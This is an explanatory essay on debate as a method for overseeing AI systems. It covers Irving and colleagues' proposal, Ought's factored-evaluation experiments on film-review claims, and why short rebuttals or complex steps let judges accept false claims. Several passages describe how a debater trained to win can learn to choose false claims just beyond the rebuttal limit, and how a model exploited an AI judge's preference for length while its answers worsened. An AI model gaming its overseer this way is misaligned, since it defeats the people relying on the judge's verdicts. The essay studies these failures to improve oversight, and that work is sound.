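# Why debate judges accept false claims when rebuttals are short or steps are complex

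## How does a debate produce a verdict, and which limits does it work under?

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them to believe. Developers can use the verdict to train the systems by rewarding only the winner, so that over many debates both learn whatever wins. The method therefore depends on the judge, because a judge who accepts false claims trains systems to make them.

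Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a gap in ordinary training. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they can't perform themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for an unaided person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, though its criticism may be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the critic a chance to respond. In a debate, this exchange continues until the judge can decide.

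### The game

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They sampled an AI judge eight times per debate and set each side's reward to its share of the votes, so a side with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and its opponent received 0.25.

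Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins, even though the debate has not covered other considerations, such as beaches. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who abandons a line of argument loses.

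Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training a model against a copy of itself should push both copies towards the truth. Neither side has to lie, and both may give the same answer. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one side the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and call them the honest and dishonest debaters.

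Irving and colleagues treat their central claim as an empirical question, and it depends on two conditions. The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute. The judge must also be capable enough. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a threshold of judging ability above which debate corrects the judge's errors and below which it makes them worse. The paper offers this as an intuition, and nobody knew then whether ordinary people were above the threshold.

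The 2018 paper included one small test, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to name a digit from six of its bright pixels. Two debaters each committed to a label and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. That figure dropped to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one wrong label in advance.

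Debaters could not misreport a pixel, so the result is weak evidence about arguments in words, but the remaining errors are more informative. They clustered on a few digits. The dishonest debater could easily pass off a 4 as a 9, or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules of the game caused these errors. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater could not disprove an 8 in the natural way, by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

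### Why one flaw should defeat a whole argument

Competitive debating penalizes a team that leaves an opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues wanted the opposite rule, under which a debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made.

Without the one-flaw rule, short debates could not settle large questions. A dishonest debater could surround one false statement with twenty true ones, and an opponent who had to answer all of them would run out of room. Under the rule, the opponent needs to answer only the false statement. The judge can then treat the rest as undisputed, assuming that a capable opponent attacks the weakest point. Similarly, the best opening move in the board game Go depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

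The rule is unnatural for a judge to follow. Suppose Bob makes one stirring point and one dull point, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading. The judge should rule against Bob, even though the judge may well still believe the stirring point. The rule also works poorly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where the conclusion can hold even if any one piece fails. For those, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They did not know whether people could judge such debates reliably, since people find probabilistic arguments difficult in any format.

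### A claim tree, and two ways to judge it

A claim tree shows an argument as a main claim (the root), the subclaims that support it, and the evidence for each subclaim. The tree below adapts the 2018 paper's example of debaters arguing about how many primes a range contains.

```
ROOT CLAIM   There are 9 primes from 1 to 20.
 |
 |-- SUBCLAIM A   There are 4 primes from 1 to 10.
 |       EVIDENCE   2, 3, 5, 7
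 |
 |-- SUBCLAIM B   There are 5 primes from 11 to 20.
         EVIDENCE   11, 13, 15, 17, 19
```

The root claim is false because the correct count is eight, not nine. The tree contains three steps: from the first list to subclaim A, from the second list to subclaim B, and from the two subclaims to the root. The first step is sound, and so is the third, since four and five make nine. The second is faulty because 15 is not prime. When a root claim is false but the evidence is true, at least one step beneath the root must be faulty, so the honest debater has an error to find.

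A rebuttal is whatever the opposing side puts forward against a step. Here "15 is 3 times 5" is enough.

In a debate, the two sides would reach that rebuttal by recursion, which means they keep arguing about one disputed subclaim and leave the others alone. Bob disputes subclaim B, Alice defends it with her list, Bob points to 15, and the judge checks one multiplication without looking at subclaim A. This saves little work in a tree this small, but for a range of a million numbers, the debaters reach a single number in about twenty rounds by halving the range each turn.

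In a January 2020 experiment, the research group Ought used a different arrangement, called factored evaluation. Judges together examine every step, but a person judging one step does not see the others. In the example, one judge would see only the root and its two subclaims, and would estimate how likely the root is if the subclaims are true. That judge should approve the step, even though the root is false. Another judge would see the list containing 15 and should object. Ought combined the answers using a weakest-link rule, which accepts the tree only if judges consider every step valid.

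Recursion and factored evaluation both reject a claim if one of its steps is judged to be bad. Recursion relies on the debaters to steer towards the fault. Factored evaluation doesn't, but it requires someone to judge every step, which makes true claims more likely to be rejected by mistake. If judges approved sound steps nine times in ten, independently of one another, a true claim with three steps would survive 73% of the time and a true claim with twenty steps only 12%. A false claim with a single fault gets through whenever the judges of that step miss it.

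### Four limits

A wrong verdict can come from four different shortages, and extra supply of one often does nothing for another.

Rebuttal length is the easiest limit to set. When Kenton and colleagues ran preliminary debates without a word limit, the critic's messages kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, because the AI judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from saying enough, or from putting its case clearly, where a fuller explanation might have helped the judge.

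The number of turns, or of levels in a claim tree, determines how many replies the judge hears. If the vacation debate stops one turn early, the judge never learns about expedited passports and chooses Alaska. A longer objection from Alice would not have helped. Irving and colleagues also worried that a losing debater could delay defeat past the final turn, and proposed letting debaters argue that the question cannot be settled in the turns available. Length and number of turns together make up the rebuttal budget, the total room a debater has to argue against a claim.

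Judges are limited in how much they can read and what they can check. A judge who can keep only three statements in mind may be unable to follow a debate a hundred statements long, even if each statement makes sense by itself. Well-designed rules can greatly reduce the reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single alleged error, so the judge looks only at that place in the transcript, however long it is. The judge still has to understand what is there. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference about objects the judge has never heard of. They argue that a judge with basic mathematics could check the logical form of the inference without knowing the terms. They also ask whether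 a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but is not.

The debaters' own computation is another limit. Ample room for rebuttal and an excellent judge don't help an honest debater who does not know where the flaw is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build long arguments in which neither side could find the fatal error, though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Debaters may also be unable to write out all their reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning can be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long for that system to produce in a form that people can judge.

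### Which wrong verdict does more harm

A false positive is a false claim that the judging process accepts, and a false negative is a true claim that it rejects. The distinction matters when the judge rules on a single claim, as with a claim tree or a proposed solution to a problem. In a debate between one right and one wrong answer, the two errors occur together, because a judge who accepts the wrong answer also rejects the right one.

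Ought first wanted high precision, meaning that nearly all accepted claims are true, and only then tried to accept as many true claims as possible. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* why false positives are worse in training. A false positive teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward from a good answer.

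Simple arithmetic gives no reason to rank one kind of error as worse than the other. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. True claims then earn an average reward of 0.9 and false claims 0.3, a gap of 0.6 in favour of the truth. Swapping the error rates changes the averages to 0.7 and 0.1, which leaves the same gap. By this measure, random errors of either kind would do equal damage. Experiments only partly support that. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty automatic graders in AI training and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. But they also cite code-writing experiments in which false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same gap. With the gap cut to 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 without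 added errors.

When a judge's errors follow a pattern, however, a rare error can become a common one, because a model that happens on a kind of false claim the judge accepts is rewarded for it and produces more of the same. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives a model can learn to trigger have led training to stall or collapse, sometimes from a low initial error rate. Kenton and colleagues saw this process in comparison runs with a judge but no critic, where the model's reward kept rising while its answers to mathematics problems got worse. Patterned false negatives also do harm by steering a model away from some good answers, but the model can still earn its reward with other true ones. A judge could avoid every false positive by rejecting everything, but the model would then learn nothing.

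Ought traced most of the false positives in its experiment to two failures. In the first, material that would refute a false claim exists, but the rebuttal allowed to the honest side is too short to include it. In the second, a single step is so complex that the judge approves a faulty inference without noticing what is missing from it.

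## What went wrong when people judged arguments one step at a time?

The evidence for both failures comes from an experiment that used no AI. Ought, a non-profit, considered the AI systems of 2019 too weak for open-ended reasoning, so it had people play the parts that AI systems would later take over. At first, participants split up the work of answering a question, for example by dividing it into easier questions and combining the answers. In March 2019, Ought switched to having them split up the work of judging finished answers, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku puzzle.

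### The game that Ought set aside

In the version Ought described in October 2019, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other, whom Ought called malicious, tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quote appeared in it.

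The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. Each question received two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them, asking further questions if necessary. The process ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking anything. In this recursive process the judges decided which points to examine further, whereas in a debate the debaters decide.

More than 60 people worked on Ought's experiments that autumn, for over 150 hours a week in total, but the experiments did not show that the method worked reliably. The researchers had expected participants to find good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but many of the strategies participants tried suited only this game and this kind of review. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. The trees of questions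 also grew enormous. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

Ought tried to limit the size by having the two experts agree on a single path to explore and concede everything else. It then decided on a larger change, in which its own staff would devise the strategies and participants would test them in small pieces, starting with trees one layer deep. Drawing on the game, William Saunders had suggested asking the experts for a complete argument in a standard format at the outset, and then checking it. The next experiment took much the same form, and Saunders was the first author of the report on it.

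### One claim in three versions

For that experiment, Ought used 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read each review and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and this opinion counted as the truth. The same expert built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false, using quotes from the review as evidence. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotes to rebut each step but could not add any explanation.

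Every claim appeared in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim and had to guess. At depth 1, they also saw 200 characters each of supporting and rebuttal quotes. For the longest reviews, at about 5,000 characters, that was less than a tenth of the text. At depth 2, the argument also had subclaims. Some people judged the step from the subclaims to the root claim, others judged the step from a few quotes to one subclaim, and all saw rebuttal quotes.

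Nobody answered the rebuttals, so the exchange was much more limited than a debate. But it isolated what Ought wanted to measure, which was whether people who each see a fragment can together tell a good argument from a bad one.

At least four people judged every step in 49 of the 51 trees. These 49 trees had 24 true root claims and 25 false ones, and received 2,722 judgments in total.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
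|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Average judgments per step | 16.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

(Ought printed 18.86 for the first average, but 826 judgments of 49 steps come to 16.9.)

Judges answered with percentages, which the researchers turned into a verdict on each step using a percentile and a threshold. The percentile reduced the judges' answers to one number. The 50th percentile is the median, and a lower one gives more weight to the sceptics. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step counted as valid if its percentile value exceeded the threshold. The weakest-link rule then gave the verdict on the whole tree.

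### How well the judges did

At depth 0 the judges did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false" they were correct on 20 of the 51 claims. This means people could not guess the answers from general knowledge about films, so any success at depths 1 and 2 had to come from the quotes and arguments.

For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that the process accepts, precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

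| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The researchers wrote that they had restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but only the last column adds up to 49. The columns for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall pattern.

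A bigger problem is that they chose the settings after seeing the data, using the same trees they then scored. The depth-0 column shows how much this can inflate the results. Those judges knew nothing about the reviews, yet the search found a setting with perfect precision, because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. The tuned accuracy of 0.55 means little, since rejecting every claim would have given 0.51. The results at depths 1 and 2 are better, but they are also partly due to luck.

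The best setting for depth 2 uses the 1st percentile of seven or eight answers, which is almost the same as the lowest answer. Each tree drew about 32 judgments on average, so in effect a claim failed if any one of them fell below 23%. This rule keeps false claims out, but here it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. It makes the verdict depend on how many people judge a step, which Ought did not hold constant.

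Other settings gave noticeably worse results at the same depth:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The middle row is arguably closest to what someone might have chosen in advance. In that row, half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones were accepted. If the verdicts had been used as rewards, the average reward would have been 0.50 for true claims and 0.32 for false ones. With so few trees, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

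The results depended so heavily on the settings because judges gave widely different answers to the same step. They also leaned towards belief. The average answer was above 50% for most steps, even for false claims that an expert had made up. Nearly all judges believed some of the true claims, but there was no false claim that nearly all of them rejected. Averaging therefore tends to hide the answers of the few judges who notice a flaw, and Ought found that it would have led to accepting more false claims.

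The weakest step in each tree provides the clearest sign that the judgments contained real information. Ought rated each step by the 25th percentile of its answers, and found a step rated below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false root claims but only one of the 24 with true ones. If the answers were unrelated to the truth, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because other cut-offs were available, but the difference is probably not just noise. Still, in the other 16 trees with false root claims, no step was rated that low.

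The experiment did not show that dividing an argument into more steps helps. Accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2, a difference of about two trees, which Ought did not claim was significant. The setup also slightly favoured depth 2, because a judge of the root claim there could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, though some of the extra text was only a standard template. The missing evidence that depth helps is a serious gap, because the hope behind factored evaluation is that deeper trees will let people judge claims too hard to judge in one piece.

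The claims may also have been easier than those a judge would meet in practice. Ought's employees wrote them knowing the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The claims stayed close to the text, since a small tree has no room for a long chain of inference. The researchers, however, took the mediocre results as a sign that they had not happened to choose convenient claims. They also suggested that untrained experts might argue less well for false claims than for true ones. If so, the results would overstate how well the judges would do against a skilled liar, which an AI system trained to win may well become.

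The judges also weren't fully isolated from other steps, because the pool of participants was small. Many people judged several steps of the same tree and could carry over what they had learned. Ought scheduled around this where it could and discarded judgments from people who said it had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. The judges disagreed so much that the researchers suspected the task was unclear. They suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

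### Nine false claims that got through

Ought read the depth-2 trees, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, to see why verdicts went wrong. It counted nine false positives, and its list of causes covers nine separate trees, although the precision and recall it published for the same setting imply eight. It listed every cause that seemed to have contributed substantially, so most trees appear in more than one row.

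| Cause of the false positive | Trees (of 9) | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked that evidence for part of the claim was missing | 8 | Let rebuttals make claims as well as quote; better instructions and training for judges |
| Individual steps were very complex | 8 | More practice and feedback; simpler steps, which means larger trees |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative, so it was hard to rebut and to judge | 3 | Let rebuttals make claims; train participants on figurative language |
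| The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 | Have several people review a root claim before anyone builds a tree |
| The rebuttal quotes were poorly chosen | 2 | Quality control for rebuttals |

Missing evidence and complex steps were the most common problems in the table, and seven of the nine trees had both. In an argument about a film banned in China, for example, the subclaims together seemed to establish the root claim but left out part of what it asserted. The judges did not notice, and the second expert had no way to tell them, because a quote from a review cannot show that something is missing from the argument. Because the two problems overlapped so much, the experiment cannot show how many false claims the judges would have rejected if the researchers had fixed only the rebuttals or only the steps.

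The rebuttals failed partly because of their form. An expert who can only use quotes can't describe a gap in the evidence, however many characters are available. Length mattered most when a supporting quote was misleading out of context. For example, the evidence against a claim about "high-school activists" was scattered across the review. The researchers wrote that many claims had this structure, but they listed ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause for only three of the nine trees.

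Three of the nine trees may not have involved real mistakes, since on a second look the root claim was not clearly false. Of the remaining six, judges overlooked missing evidence in five and faced very complex steps in five; four trees had both problems. The pattern still holds, but six trees are very few cases to base it on.

A more basic weakness is that Ought looked for causes only in the trees that had gone wrong. It did not report how often complex steps or missing evidence also appeared in the false claims that judges correctly rejected. If those features were just as common there, they would explain much less than they appear to in the table. The causes are best read as the research team's informed judgments. The remedies are even more tentative, because the researchers had tried none of them and said they could not be confident that they would work.

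### Twelve true claims that failed

With the same settings, the process rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, which made it hard to fit into a small tree. For example, one reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a whole paragraph about the petty insults its heroine puts up with until she snaps. A reader of the full paragraph would sense the approval, but no single sentence is strong evidence of it.

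In five cases the root claim was itself ambiguous, so that its truth was open to dispute. The rest of the causes were errors in building the tree. Ought found three trees without clear enough evidence, three with poorly defined claims and three with subclaims that were more specific than they needed to be. Such errors contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. (The list of causes covers only 11 trees, so one rejection has no explanation.)

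Larger trees were the suggested remedy for both indirect evidence and complex steps, but under the weakest-link rule they also give judges more chances to reject a true claim. The trees averaged 4.2 steps and half of the true claims were accepted, which is what would happen if judges approved each sound step about 85% of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, only a quarter of true claims would be accepted with trees twice as large. Larger trees would help only if their smaller steps were easy enough to judge that the approval rate rose well above 85%, and the comparison between depths 1 and 2 was too weak to show whether this happens.

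### Whether Ought followed up

The January 2020 report outlined a next round in which rebuttals would become claims with supporting quotes and rebuttals of their own. Trees would grow to five levels, and eventually people would judge claims about entire collections of books.

But the work had stopped by then. Ought (2020) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that October that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built a forecasting tool called Elicit. In a longer post about the tool, *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought still described factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven", and argued that good reasoning could become abundant only through automation, because human work was too expensive.

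Evans (2020) shared the results on the discussion site LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later asked whether this was the final update, since the findings did not seem very conclusive and the promised experiments had not appeared. Nobody replied in the thread.

Ought never published a test of fuller rebuttals or simpler steps with human judges, and *Updates*, its list of its own posts, has no later report on human judges. The list includes a software library and tutorial for dividing up reasoning among language models, and it ends with Elicit becoming an independent company. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought's staff were unsure who else was still pursuing the idea, though they named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. Ought was using it to break a question about a scientific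 paper, such as whether a study was double-blind, into small questions that a language model could answer from a single paragraph.

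## When does a false claim survive a short rebuttal but fall to a longer one?

The case for longer rebuttals rests on Ought's account of how short ones fail. Many of the claims in its experiment followed the same pattern. A short quote makes a false claim more than 60% likely to a judge who sees nothing else. A judge who had also read the whole review would put the claim below 10%, because the rest of the text cancels the quote or explains it away. With S for the claim, q for the quote and t for the full text:

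P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The rebutting expert has only 200 characters, and a quote that short with the same cancelling effect is hard to find. If the cut-off is 50%, the judge accepts the claim even though the expert knows where to find the material that refutes it. Ought reported no measurements behind the two figures, so they are best read as a rough description of what its researchers saw in the trees.

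### The high-school activists

One claim, in simplified form, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Its two supporting quotes, 82 characters in total, were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant adults he finds immature, but "kids" and "brats" also fit teenagers.

The review contains evidence against the claim. For instance, one of the activists is a college graduate. A quote showing this would probably fit into 200 characters, but a group with one graduate could still consist mostly of schoolchildren. To rule that out, the expert would need several remarks from different parts of the review, because each is only a hint by itself.

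Ought mentions other cases in which a slightly longer quote, of perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough. If a sentence of praise is obviously sarcastic to anyone who has read the sentence before it, a 300-character limit lets the expert show both sentences, so the judge can recognize the sarcasm. In the activists' case, the same increase might allow only one more hint and leave the judge still unsure.

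When the relevant context is spread through the whole review, Ought gives a length of about 5,000 characters. That is the length of the full text, but an expert might need to quote only five or six well-chosen sentences. Nobody worked out the shortest sufficient rebuttal for any of the claims, so it is unknown how many of the false positives 300 characters would have been enough to refute, how many would have needed 1,000, and how many would have survived a rebuttal of any length.

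### Sorting false claims by what it takes to refute them

| Shortest sufficient rebuttal | Verdict if both sides argue well | What more room would do |
|---|---|---|
| Within the budget | The judge rejects the claim | Nothing; there is enough already |
| Over the budget, but finite | The judge accepts the claim | Reverse the verdict, once there is enough |
| Beyond any affordable budget | The judge accepts the claim | Nothing that the designer can pay for |

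A claim's place in this table depends on the judge, the cut-off and the form rebuttals may take. An expert who could only quote could not have rebutted the argument about the film banned in China at any length, but an expert allowed to write a sentence could have pointed out the gap in fewer than 100 characters. Some judges would not be persuaded by any amount of evidence, so a longer rebuttal would not help with them.

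A debater rewarded for winning gets the full reward for a false argument if refuting it takes even slightly more than the limit allows. Suppose the limit is enough to refute 95 of every 100 false arguments a debater might make. A debater choosing among them at random would win five debates in a hundred, but one that had learned which five work could win every time. Training teaches the debater to choose those five, even though no one intends it to.

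A debater earns the same reward for a false claim that no rebuttal could refute, however long, as for one that could be refuted if the length limit were higher. The difference matters to the designer, who can make the second kind refutable by raising the limit. But the debater then has a reason to look for false claims whose rebuttals are just over the new limit. A designer who tested the higher limit only on the old false claims would therefore overestimate how much it helps.

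In their experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong labels for every image, and counted the dishonest side as the winner if any of the nine succeeded. The honest side's 88.9% was therefore measured against the most effective lie available for each image. An expert wrote Ought's false claims, one per review, without searching for the most effective one.

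AI judges also err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Elasky and colleagues found that false positives made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 experimental settings, although the two kinds of error were about equally common with one weak pair of models. These counts do not show whether a longer rebuttal would have changed the verdicts.

### How many facts does it take?

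An invented example shows how the verdict depends on the length allowed for a rebuttal. A misleading quote makes a judge 80% confident in a false claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. The honest debater can cite facts against the claim, each of which takes 100 characters to state. The facts are independent, so each one divides the odds by 1.5 no matter how many came before it.

| Facts shown | Characters | Odds for the claim | Judge's confidence |
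|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 6 | 600 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 9 | 900 | 0.10 | 9% |

When the rebuttal is limited to 200 characters, the judge gives the false claim a 64% probability and accepts it, since the cut-off is 50%. The judge still accepts it at 300 characters. The judge first rejects the claim at 400 characters, but remains far from certain. The rebuttal needs nine facts to bring the probability below 10%, where a reader of the whole text would put it.

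The number of facts needed is the smallest whole number above ln(4) / ln(1.5), which is about 3.4, so the honest debater needs four. In this formula, the strength of the misleading quote matters less than the strength of the facts. A quote that made the judge 90% confident would more than double the odds, to 9 to 1, but the honest debater would need only two more facts. At the original odds of 4 to 1, two facts would be enough if each divided the odds by 3, but if each divided them by only 1.1, the honest debater would need 15 facts and 1,500 characters.

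Requiring more confidence to accept a claim can substitute for allowing a longer rebuttal. With a cut-off of 69%, which worked best for Ought's depth-1 judges, two facts would have been enough for the judge to reject the false claim. But that cut-off also rejects every true claim that leaves the judge at 64% confidence.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the general form of this calculation. It uses the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. Each debater shows its strongest evidence, up to N pieces. The judge's final belief is the starting belief, plus the evidence one side has shown, minus the evidence the other has shown. The judge's error is the difference in total strength between the evidence each side had no room to show. In the example, the dishonest debater has shown its one good quote,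 but the honest debater reaches the limit with seven facts unshown.

Real facts overlap, which makes rebuttal even harder for the honest side. If the judge knows that an activist has graduated from college, hearing that she also has a job adds little. Suppose each fact moved the log-odds half as far as the one before. All the facts together would then move them no more than twice as far as the first, and the judge's confidence in the false claim would never drop below 64%. The claim would survive a rebuttal of any length, even though every fact counted against it.

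Extra room for rebuttal can also make no difference until there is enough of it. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game in which the debaters take turns revealing true features of the world, N each. If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal all of them alone, and the truth wins. With N + 1 relevant features, the debate can come out as wrong as possible. Suppose ten conditions all hold, but the dishonest debater denies it. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding beforehand, an honest debater who confirms eight leaves the judge only 25% confident that all ten hold, and confirming a ninth raises this to 50%. The dishonest debater can keep quiet about the rest. If the answer instead depends on whether the number of conditions that hold is odd or even, the judge stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. A designer who raised the limit a little and saw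 no improvement might wrongly conclude that the limit was not the problem.

### Many claims, one budget

A dishonest debater can also make more claims than the honest debater has room to refute. How well this works depends on the judge's rules. Under the judging instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a study of debates between language models, debaters must address every major opposing argument, and any argument they drop counts as conceded. If ten weak claims each take 100 characters to refute, an honest debater limited to 200 characters can answer only two and, under these rules, concedes the other eight.

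Some claims can take more turns to answer than to make. Kovařík and Carey construct an example by adding an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to a question. If nobody mentions either, the judge's belief doesn't change. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's confidence in the right answer collapses, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, revealing the fix takes several turns. If it takes three, a debater with nine turns uses them all to answer three such distractions and never gets to the original question.

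Under the one-flaw rule, the honest debater needs only enough room for the shortest possible rebuttal. Each extra claim therefore puts the dishonest debater at risk, because that claim might be easy to refute. The dishonest debater does better by making a few claims that each take more room to refute than the limit allows.

This protection fails if the judge keeps believing whatever the honest debater did not rebut. Suppose ten weak claims each multiply the odds of a false conclusion by 1.3. A judge who starts out 50% confident in the conclusion ends up 93% confident. If the honest debater then shows that two of the claims are false, and the judge discards those two but keeps the other eight, the judge's confidence drops only to 89%. Even if the judge now distrusted the dishonest debater and let each remaining claim multiply the odds by only 1.05, the judge would be 60% confident.

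Telling judges to vote against anyone caught lying is only a partial solution, because proving a lie takes space in the rebuttal. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested free-text debates with quotes from a source, also notes that the judge cannot always determine whether a debater has lied.

### Longer quotes

Raising the limit is the simplest remedy, and it fixes the cases where 300 characters are enough for the rebuttal. It also gives the judge more to read, which hardly matters for a film review. But debate is meant for material that no judge could read in full, so a limit that grew with the material would defeat its purpose.

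A higher character limit also gives the dishonest debater more room. Suppose that in the invented example, each 100 characters beyond the first 200 also lets the dishonest debater add a supporting quote. If each new quote multiplies the odds by 1.5, the new quotes cancel out the honest debater's new facts, and the judge stays at 64% however high the limit. If each multiplies them by 1.2, the honest debater needs five facts instead of four. Longer debates help only when the honest side's next piece of evidence is stronger than the dishonest side's. That may well be usual, since a text probably contains only a few passages that mislead out of context, but nobody has established it.

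The digit experiment fits this guess. When Irving and colleagues allowed each debater three pixels instead of two, the honest side's success rate rose from 85.2% to 88.9%. Some of the gain may have come from the judge, because the three-pixel debates used a separately trained classifier that was also better at reading randomly chosen pixels.

Lengthening the rebuttals while leaving the supporting quotes as they are might reduce false positives but increase false negatives, because the designer does not know in advance which claims are false. In Ought's set-up, the second expert rebutted true claims as well, and for those the extra room would go to the side arguing against the truth.

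Kovařík and Carey point out that if debaters show their strongest evidence first, nothing still to come can be stronger than the last piece shown. The effect of that piece therefore helps show whether a limit is too tight. If an honest debater's last fact still divided the judge's odds on the false claim by 1.5, the debater might have won with more room. If it barely moved the judge, a slightly longer quote is unlikely to help. The same reasoning lets a judge end a debate early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

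### Rebuttals stated as claims

Rebuttals could also be claims, as Ought planned for its next round. A claim can be much shorter than the evidence for it. In the invented example, the nine facts take 900 characters as quotes but only 180 as assertions of 20 characters each ("One is a graduate." has 18).

The judge has no reason to believe a bare assertion, but the opponent's response can provide a reason. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. A debater can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If the statement is a lie, the opponent can win by revealing that pixel, so an opponent who doesn't has in effect admitted that the statement is true. The debaters thus need evidence only for the points they dispute. The researchers found it extremely difficult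 to lie in this game, but they played it only informally, with people who knew how to play.

Claims that something is absent from a text work particularly well. If the review never placed the activists in a school, the expert could say so in one line that covers all 5,000 characters. If that claim were false, the other side could disprove it with one short quote.

The dishonest side can use the same device against a true claim, by asserting something false and leaving the honest side to find the evidence against it. Judges would also have more to evaluate. One rebuttal claim per step would double the 207 steps in the depth-2 trees to 414, before anyone answered a rebuttal. With each added judgment, a judge could believe a false rebuttal and reject a true claim, or doubt a sound rebuttal and accept a false claim.

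### Recursion on the rebuttal

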